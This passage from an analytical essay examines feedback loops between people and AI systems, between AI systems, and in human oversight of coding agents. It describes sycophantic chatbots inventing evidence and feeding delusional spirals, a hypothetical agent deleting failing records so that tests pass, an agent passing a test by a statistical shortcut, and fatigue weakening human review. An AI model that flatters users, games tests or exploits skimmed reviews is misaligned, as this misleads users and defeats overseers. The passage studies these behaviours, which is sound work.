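Negative feedback pushes against a deviation, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that is too warm. Positive feedback pushes in the same direction as the deviation. If each trip around the loop multiplies a deviation d by the loop gain g, the deviation becomes d × gⁿ after n trips. It dies out when g is between −1 and 1 and grows when g is above 1 or below −1. A supervisor who corrects 80% of an error in each round leaves 20% of it, which is a gain of 0.2. If she overcorrects and turns an error of 1 into −1.5, the gain is −1.5 and the next round makes the error 2.25, so her corrections make the error larger even though the feedback is negative.

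Delay can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has to keep the right number of servers running for the payments program, and in each round it adds the number missing according to its latest reading. If the reading is current, a shortage of ten is gone after one round. If the reading is one round old, the agent keeps adding servers after the shortage has ended, and the program swings indefinitely between ten too few and ten too many. The swings would die out if the agent corrected only half of each shortage or surplus it read.

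### Two pricing programs

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), describes a simple case of positive feedback between programs. A member of his lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each.

Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

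0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that loop gain, prices double about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring that to $23.7 million, the peak he recorded on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and charged enough to buy profnath's if an order came in. Neither program was designed to raise the general price, so this was not collusion.

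A smaller markup would not have made the prices settle at a sensible level. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the gain would have been just below 1 and both prices would have slid slowly towards zero, because each rule only multiplied the other seller's price. Suppose instead that bordeebook had averaged its old multiple of profnath's price with a fixed $100, based on what such books usually cost. The gain would have been 0.634, and bordeebook's price would have settled at about $137 from any starting point. An error of $100 would have shrunk to about $1 in ten rounds. A price ceiling would also have ended the climb, but both prices would have stayed at the ceiling.

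Somebody apparently noticed eventually, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the sellers had kept the same pricing rules, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in 51 days. Restoring the payments program from a backup has the same weakness as resetting the prices, because it removes the accumulated error without changing the loop gain.

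### A user and an agreeable assistant

A user's belief and an assistant's agreement can also reinforce each other. The user mentions a suspicion, the assistant supports it, and she returns to it more convinced. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told.

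The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. With probability π, the chatbot answers sycophantically, offering whatever evidence best supports what she just said and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen piece of real evidence, which favours the truth 60% of the time. The user updates her belief correctly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

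Each answer multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a surplus of twelve misleading answers makes her 99% sure of something false. If q is her current belief in the false claim, the chance that the next answer supports it is

πq + 0.4(1 − π).

When π is 0.8, this is above one half once q exceeds 52.5%. A user who drifts past that tipping point by chance will tend to drift further, while one who stays below it will tend towards the truth. When π is 0.5, the tipping point is 60%. When π is below about 0.17, there is no tipping point, because even a convinced user would hear more for the truth than against it.

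Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became 99% sure of the false claim at some point. Even when π was 0.1, users became that sure significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, although there is no tipping point at that value and only a run of bad luck can make a user so certain. For comparison, they cite measurements that put sycophancy in leading models at 50–70%.

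Another chatbot in the study invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled naive users, but less often at every level, and the difference can be attributed to the feedback.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. One was to restrict the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still choose which truths to mention. By the same kind of calculation, this restriction moves the tipping point for an always sycophantic chatbot from 50% to about 71%. The other remedy was awareness. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, especially against heavy sycophancy, which was easier to detect. But they were more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions, presumably because selection is harder to detect.

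Unlike most real users, the simulated user has nobody else to ask. Evidence about real users is harder to get because deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyses 390,447 chat messages donated by 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. It uses a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimates how much each endorsement raised the odds of later ones and how quickly the effect faded.

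| Path of influence | Estimated strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on itself had the largest accumulated effect, corresponding on average to roughly tripled odds of another endorsement. Much of the persistence therefore came from the chatbot staying consistent with what it had already written, which is a different fault from flattering the user. Flattery was also common in the related study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where Moore, Mehta and colleagues found that 37.5% of chatbot messages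 ascribed grand significance to the user.

A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it only echoed the user. This is evidence of a loop but not proof, because something outside the chat could have influenced both the user and the chatbot. The labels were also imperfect, since human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the labelling model marked as delusional were not.

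### How much bias one trip adds

Laboratory experiments can measure amplification, at least for small biases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

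Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65.3% of the time. Then 50 new people judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at baseline to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

A bias of 3.1 percentage points grew to 15.3 points in the classifier and 11.4 in the people who worked with it, an increase of about 3.7 times from one group of people to the next. All of the amplification happened in the classifier, since people picked up only part of its bias. Glickman and Sharot didn't close the loop by training another classifier on the last group's answers. The growth could not have continued at that rate for long, because the bias cannot exceed 50 points.

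When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow. The middle group, who had studied the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. The people who then saw the middle group's answers showed no detectable change from their own baseline.

The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the classifier reproduced a 3-point bias. When they were random apart from the same bias, it classified every group as sad, because it had little else to learn from and could best predict the labels by favouring the more common answer.

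The experiment also separated what participants saw from what Glickman and Sharot told them about it.

| Answers came from | Participants believed they came from | Switched when the answers disagreed | "More sad" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| People | People | 11.3% | 51.5% (average over all blocks) |

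Labelling human answers as AI nearly tripled participants' willingness to switch. How much bias a person passes on therefore depends partly on what she believes about her partner, so a designer could change it by changing a label.

The same feedback process can also make people more accurate. In a study by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people worked with several algorithms on a task about moving dots. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with an accurate algorithm, while a biased one made them more biased. These two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last.

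### Models talking to one another

In 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between instances of its Claude models. Each instance was told only to interact with another, according to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). Ko and Geiping (2026), summarising the result for Claude Opus 4 in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, write that more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with hardly any words. Anthropic called this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

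One proposed explanation is that each instance reflects a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, which would mean a gain above 1. But the conversations settled, so the gain must have fallen as they approached the end state. Unlike the pricing programs, a conversation can't be described by a single constant gain.

Ko and Geiping studied such drift under controlled conditions by having seven language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. The two sides were sometimes copies of one model and sometimes different models. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the debates ended. Debates between copies of a model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints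 was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones.

When two different models were paired, each moved towards the other's usual endpoint, but not equally. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, changed little but strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Testing a model with copies of itself would therefore miss part of how it behaves with other models.

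Drift is not necessarily error. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let copies of a model talk to each other for 60 messages, then surveyed the model's worldview and tested its safety. The dialogues shifted the models' stated beliefs in consistent directions, and several models reached the "spiritual bliss" state. Safe responses became more common after a dialogue, and the "bliss" dialogues produced the most aligned responses overall. This is only partly reassuring for agents with a job to do, because two coding agents that drifted into exchanging gratitude might be safe but would no longer be working on the payments program they were meant to fix.

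The models in these experiments also had no user and no outside facts to check, which removed most of what could have interrupted the drift. Three agents working in a codebase have tests that can fail even when the agents agree, so their errors may be corrected where those of two chatting models would persist. It is unclear how well a loop without such checks represents working agents.

### Why pairs do not settle chains

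Agents often work in a chain, each using the output of the one before. Suppose each agent increases any error it receives by 10%. A tester who examines one handover might accept that, but after ten agents the error is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times its original size, and after 25 it is nearly 11 times as large. If each agent reduced the error by 10% instead, about a third of it would be left after ten. Errors grow along the chain if each agent multiplies them by more than 1 and shrink if it multiplies them by less, but the two cases can look similar in a single handover.

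*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the usual definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that cannot be deduced from single components. The growth of error along a chain is easier to explain, since it can be calculated by multiplying the factors at every link. But it isn't visible in any single link, and the usual test of a pair can miss it.

Lines of vehicles show how. Suppose every car tries to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead. Its acceleration is

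a = 0.21e + 1.0v,

where *e* is how many metres too large the gap is and *v* is how much faster the car ahead is going, in metres per second. If the car ahead drives steadily, the follower closes any error smoothly and without overshooting, and less than a tenth of it is left after ten seconds. By that test the pair is stable. But if the first car speeds up and slows down in a cycle of about 14 seconds, the second car's swings settle at 1.1 times the size of the first's, the third's at 1.1 times the second's, and so on. The tenth follower swings 2.6 times as much as the leader. A mild variation in speed at the front can force cars far enough back to brake hard or stop.

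The follower amplifies slow swings because it reacts only after the gap has changed, and then has to make up the lost distance. Whatever the two numbers in the rule are, some slow swings will grow as long as the cars keep a fixed distance and react only to the one ahead. Each car can prevent this by leaving a larger gap at higher speed. With the numbers above, adding the distance it covers in about 0.92 seconds to the gap is enough to stop swings of any length from growing. Control engineers call such a line *string stable*.

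Loop gain and growth along a chain are therefore separate. Every follower in the example corrects its own error over time, but the line still amplifies the disturbance. Even if a developer has shown that an agent recovers from a bad input, the agent may still pass on a larger error while recovering. The calculation is the same whether people or programs are driving, but real drivers and agents don't follow one fixed rule, so the factor would have to be measured for each kind of link.

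### What the shared mathematics establishes

A loop's gain is more informative than the common control diagram because it can be used to predict whether an error will grow. It also shows that the same kinds of remedy apply in every loop, namely weakening a link, shortening a delay, or adding something that doesn't depend on the other party. The fixed $100 in the repaired pricing rule, the impartial evidence in Chandra and colleagues' simulation and a failing test in a codebase are examples of the third.

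But the prediction requires a measured gain, and solving one loop does not provide the gain of another, so the shared mathematics does not achieve the reduction that the formal version of the thesis needs. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes people and machines as coupled control loops that act to reduce the difference between a perceived state and a goal. It presents this only as a conceptual framework and design heuristic, and leaves open whether the framework predicts users' behaviour better than established concepts do.

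The pricing programs applied the same factors every day, but people tire, lose interest, become suspicious or talk to someone else, and any of these could lower the gain. Some damping was visible in the experiment with faces, where the first group called 56.7% of the faces "more sad" in the first block and 51.9% afterwards, without any AI involved. Suspicion seems less dependable. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

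Other people may be the most important source of damping. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that friends, family and clinicians might introduce friction or doubt where a chatbot adapts to the user's account. However, the loop can weaken this protection. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the feedback between chatbot and user also increases social isolation. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 study in *Science*, as summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that sycophantic AI can make people less willing to repair conflicts with others while increasing their trust in the AI and dependence on it. This damping may therefore be weakest late in a spiral, when the user needs it most.

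Within the same conversations, Mehta and colleagues estimated that a delusional message influenced its own author's later messages about as strongly, and with about the same half-life, whether the author was the user or the chatbot. The chatbots' accumulated self-influence was nearly three times as large, probably because they endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% for users. But all 19 participants had experienced delusional episodes. The data leave out users who grew bored or doubtful and closed the chat, so the study provides little evidence of how often human damping works.

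The measurements of AI–AI loops are not comparable with these. Ko and Geiping measured distances between texts, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured shifts in survey answers. Neither study gives a half-life for an error, and both fixed the number of turns in advance, so the models could not leave.

The evidence suggests that gains and damping differ, but it doesn't separate the effect of a person in the loop from the effects of the task, the label and the outside checks. Glickman and Sharot's experiment could make a direct comparison if it added a condition in which a second AI system replaces the last group of people and learns from the classifier's answers. Their results suggest that the second system might copy the bias without adding much, because a trained classifier's answers are more consistent than people's. If so, the human–AI loop would amplify bias more than the AI–AI loop, at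 least in that task.

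## Authority, responsibility and attention

If a second AI system could replace the last group of people in the experiment with faces, another could presumably replace the developer as the coding agent's supervisor. The common control diagram allows for this, and Overman and Bayati have already used a language model as the "human" in their game. But a defender of human oversight can object that the overseer is more than a controller that happens to be a person. The objection combines three claims:

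- *Authority:* the human has the right to decide, so others should normally comply even when they disagree.
- *Responsibility:* other people can hold the human to account for what happens.
- *Goals:* the system exists to serve the human's goals.

Authority over a decision, responsibility for it and the goals it serves don't always belong to the same person. During an operation, the surgeon decides what to do and answers for it, but the goals that matter are the unconscious patient's. A developer who approves changes to a payments program gets that right from her employer, and the goals she pursues at work are mostly the firm's. An AI supervisor might therefore be able to take over one of the three without the others.

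### Handing the roles to an AI supervisor

Authority is the easiest of the three to delegate. An orchestrator that rejects a subagent's work uses authority the developer gave it. She can't give it more authority than she has, and she can take it back, though doing so can become unrealistic. If the orchestrator approves 300 changes an hour and nobody reads its log, the developer still has the right to overrule it but doesn't know when she should.

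Other people may also dispute the delegation. If an agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer might accept that the firm has the right to decide but deny that it may leave the decision to software. The control diagram can't settle this dispute because it doesn't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, so a thief with the developer's password would occupy the same position in it as the developer.

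Responsibility includes preventing harm and answering for it afterwards. A developer can assign the daily work of prevention to an AI supervisor, but answering for harm is harder to delegate. Baum and colleagues describe answerability as a relation in which people with a stake in the outcome can demand a justification, and the responsible party has to justify what happened, excuse it or apologise. An orchestrator can generate a justification, but it has no job or licence to lose, and its explanation may not reflect what actually determined its decision. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates but do not constrain AI agents in the same way. For now, people still have to answer for harm, but after delegating the supervision they may not know enough to do so.

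People can delegate the work of pursuing or interpreting their goals, but they remain the ones whose goals count. An AI supervisor might do both jobs well for the developer, but it would still need some way to find out when her goals had changed or had never been clear even to her.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be in the loop and have hardly any control, for example if her task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The theory does not require any power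 that only humans have, so delegating a decision to a machine does not automatically destroy responsibility for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
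- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only by checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A coding agent that makes the tests pass by deleting the records that cause failures has the same fault, since it responds to the test results and not to the developer's reason for wanting the tests to pass.

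An AI supervisor could satisfy the tracking condition, which applies regardless of how many systems stand between the human and the effect. The tracing condition is stricter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), require that some person understands and endorses what the system does. Without such a person, a system is not under meaningful human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. A chain of oversight can therefore include an AI supervisor, but it must end with a person.

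Their aircraft example shows how this could work for both oversight and coordination. When two planes come dangerously close, their collision-avoidance systems quickly coordinate maneuvers to avoid a collision. Pilots defer to these systems by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override them, and there are policies for when they should. For example, a pilot may have to override the system if the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. People remain answerable even though the machines coordinate with each other. A pilot who could not have prevented a collision in the moment may still be responsible for failing to check the system before the flight. If the pilot made the proper checks, responsibility may trace back to an engineer or inspector.

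The conditions do not settle who has authority or whose goals should count. They require human reasons, but these could be the reasons of operators, designers or legislators, and deciding whose are relevant is a moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidelines for safety-critical systems.

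A group can also fail to track a person's reasons when each member tracks them. Each of the three coding agents would have edited the code differently if its instructions had been different, so each responded to the developer's reasons. But their combined work didn't, because it produced a program that doesn't run, which she had no reason to want.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues try to show how a person can keep this kind of control over an agent that acts too often for anyone to approve each step. Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which typically covers

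- the purposes of the work, and which of them come first in a conflict;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't decide a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Suppose that over a week the agent declines several meetings, each reasonably, because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. But most of the refusals are to students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. She would reject this pattern, but she could not see it by looking at any single refusal.

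An AI supervisor that checked each refusal against the written agenda would have approved them all. A better one might have noticed the pattern, but only she could confirm that it was a mistake. She hadn't written down how much supervising students mattered to her, and she may not have fully realised it herself. This is a problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human already knows what she wants. A modeller could let her learn what she wants along with the robot, but her considered judgement would still determine the right answer.

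Baum and colleagues argue that maintaining the agenda is also how the principal meets her responsibility:

1. People who take on a role, such as a driver or a surgeon, have a duty to guard against the harms that come with it.
2. The agenda sets out what the principal's roles require of her.
3. Once she has delegated the work to an agent, guarding against harm consists in writing the agenda, monitoring how the agent follows it and revising it.
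4. Therefore, by doing these things, she fulfils her duty.

If harm still occurs within the scope of her role, she has to answer for it even if she did nothing wrong. The paper calls this *strict moral answerability*. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Having to answer is also different from being to blame, since she may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If her agenda was adequate but the software failed to follow it, the software provider has to answer. Several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

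The third premise is the most open to doubt. If the group leader has time to inspect only one day's correspondence a month, it is unclear whether she is guarding against anything. Baum and colleagues reply that perfunctory checks don't count, and that people should not deploy high-risk agents until they can oversee them properly. This reply keeps the premise intact but makes the account depend on how much attention overseers have.

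The account also covers only one person who supervises one or more agents. It leaves out agents that negotiate jointly, groups of people who share oversight, and principals that are institutions. Baum and colleagues say the control architecture could accommodate several principals, but the analysis of responsibility "resists straightforward extension". This is some evidence that responsibility is a separate problem from control. But the difficulty arises when there are several principals or the principal is an institution, so it can occur with a single agent too. Even the payments developer may be outside the account's scope, because she works for a firm.

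### How developers oversee agents

Every version of human oversight needs someone to read at least some of what the agents have done. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they do this, for about an hour each (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight in advance.

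Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. This resembles anticipatory oversight, though some developers kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent would do.

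They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Those who did watch relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Some found it hard to correct an agent midway, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of what they discussed was review after the work was done. Developers found the agents' code harder to review than their own because they hadn't written it, and they felt they had to check everything again after each correction. One still read and approved every line. Others used shortcuts:

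- They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

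Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers can expose mistakes that only one agent makes, but not correlated failures, where both make the same mistake.

These are self-reports, so they show which shortcuts developers take but not how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that longer and more complex tasks could make live monitoring more important and review harder.

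Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe an error that such shortcuts would miss. They observed a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result was within the permitted margin and passed the test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Like the wolf classifier, it had produced a correct result for a reason that wouldn't hold in other cases.

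Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can and can't do, can observe its work, and have real control over it. Companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but little of this knowledge, visibility or control. Passi and Singh use researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who is then blamed for failures that others shaped. They want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, inspect its records or withdraw its credentials, and to give overseers time and training.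 Without these, a developer named as overseer is responsible for the agent but lacks the authority and attention needed to oversee it.

### When overseeing wears out the overseer

More reliable agents may not make oversight easier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a machine becomes able to do more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to take over in the rare cases when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents.

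Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve one routine request after another stop reading closely and, over time, lose the skills needed to spot a serious error. Developers may make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could favour agents that write such summaries, which users then scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred.

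Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but explanations can be wrong and people often don't read them closely. Better tools also don't help a reviewer who has been approving requests for six hours. For such reviewers, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

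The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, a task quite different from reviewing an agent's code. The paper's evidence on coding agents includes the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which took place only once and so couldn't show whether anyone's skills had declined. Samir Passi is an author of the interview study, the Data & Society report and this paper, so the three don't independently confirm one another.

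### What a common model can absorb

A defender of the thesis can reply that none of this makes humans a different kind of controller. They can treat speed and attention as model parameters that take different values for a person and a machine, and authority as a constraint on what the agent may do.

The reply works for reading speed. At 240 words a minute, a developer who did nothing else for eight hours could read about 16 logs of 7,230 words. If her agents finished 160 tasks a day, each with a log of that length, she could read a tenth of the logs. The same equation describes an AI supervisor, which could read all of them if it were ten times as fast, though it might not understand them any better.

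Skill can't be a fixed parameter if it changes with use. Suppose an agent makes N changes, a fraction p of them are faulty, and the supervisor catches a fraction c of the faults. The number that get through is

N × p × (1 − c).

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 changes, 5% of them faulty, and a supervisor catches 80% of the faults, so ten get through. If a better agent reduces the fault rate to 2% and she still catches 80%, only four get through. But if she then gets so little practice that she catches only 40%, 12 get through, and the better agent has made the program less safe. With these figures, the better agent makes the program safer only if she still catches more than 50% of the faults.

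A common model can include this by letting c, the catch rate, depend on the supervisor's recent work. An AI supervisor's catch rate might change too. One developer in the interviews noticed that agents start doing "random things" after half an hour or an hour, as the context fills up. Restarting the AI supervisor might fix that, whereas a person who has lost a skill needs practice. The same kind of model would fit both supervisors, with differences in how c changes and how to restore it.

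Nobody can use the model without knowing how c behaves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest one way to find out: plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. An AI supervisor could be tested with the same errors. Until this is measured, the claim that attention is only a parameter is right about the form of the model but doesn't help anyone choose between a human and an AI supervisor.

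A constraint on an agent's actions captures only part of authority. A designer can add a rule to Eslami and Yu's model that leaves the agent no option but to stop when the developer sends a stop command. The same rule could make a subagent obey its orchestrator. This fixes the model's failure to distinguish orders from suggestions, but it doesn't explain why the developer should be the one who can send the command, or who may change the rule. A password check could keep out the thief, but someone would still have to decide who gets a password.

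A formal model also leaves out part of responsibility. It can record that the developer answers for the agent's mistakes and can penalise her for them, but neither makes it fair to hold her to account. If she could not see what the agent was doing, the model has only formalised a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for failures she had little control over. A model can also represent anyone's goals as the quantity to maximise, and the mathematics works equally well if those goals are the thief's.

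The common model therefore accounts for differences in what supervisors can do, but not for who is entitled to supervise, who is accountable, and whose goals count. AI–AI coordination raises the same questions, so this is a weaker objection to the thesis than it may seem. The three coding agents all work for the developer's firm, so the answers may be much the same as for one agent. When agents negotiate for a buyer and a seller, neither firm has the right to stop the other's agent or choose its goals. A designer could write a rule that stops both agents, but it would have no authority unless the firms agreed to it or the law imposed it.

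## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners, human and machine

In a cooperative game, neither player has the right to command or stop the other. Researchers can replace the human player with an AI and leave almost everything else unchanged. This lets them compare the two cases in the bottom row of the earlier grid, a person dealing with an AI as a peer and two AIs dealing with each other.

If oversight and coordination are one problem, an agent that has learned to cooperate with AIs should also cooperate with people. Checking whether it does tests the practical version of the thesis, applied to a training method rather than a safeguard. The agent's failure with people would count against the thesis only if it succeeds with AIs that are equally new to it. Otherwise, it may have difficulty with any new partner.

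### Three ways to prepare for a partner

Most of the agents in these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. In *self-play*, one agent controls both players during training and improves both strategies together.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but those games are competitive. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why cooperation is different. In its competitive example, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, an agent that assumes a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets only 1 if the partner chooses differently.

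Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, distinguish two problems that self-play leaves open:

- In *zero-shot coordination*, designers build agents separately, without agreeing on a strategy, and the agents then have to work together at once. An example is driverless cars from different firms that meet on the road. Each designer can assume that the others have also prepared for strangers.
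- In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins partners who may have made no such preparations, and it usually learns about them as it goes. An example is a robot that joins an existing football team.

Researchers test zero-shot coordination through *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Human–agent play is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because the person did not learn the game by the agent's method.

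### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two strangers. Each chooses one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. The players have no shared names or positions for telling the nine better levers apart.

If two players each choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1.0 for a match, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both choose the lever that pays slightly less, they earn 0.9, and it is the only lever each can expect the other to single out.

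Self-play never finds this solution. One agent that plays with itself might settle on the fourth lever, and another on the seventh. Each earns a perfect 1.0 every time in training, but they earn nothing when paired with each other.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, changes the training partner. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and J is their expected reward, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

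E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs of the game unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. Here φ can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers but has to leave the 0.9 lever where it is. An agent that favours the fourth lever now matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to choose the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if one player uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

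The solution could also work with people who haven't thought the game through. Suppose a fraction q of people choose the 0.9 lever and the rest choose a 1.0 lever at random. The agent earns 0.9q on average by choosing the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 by choosing any particular 1.0 lever, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 11%.

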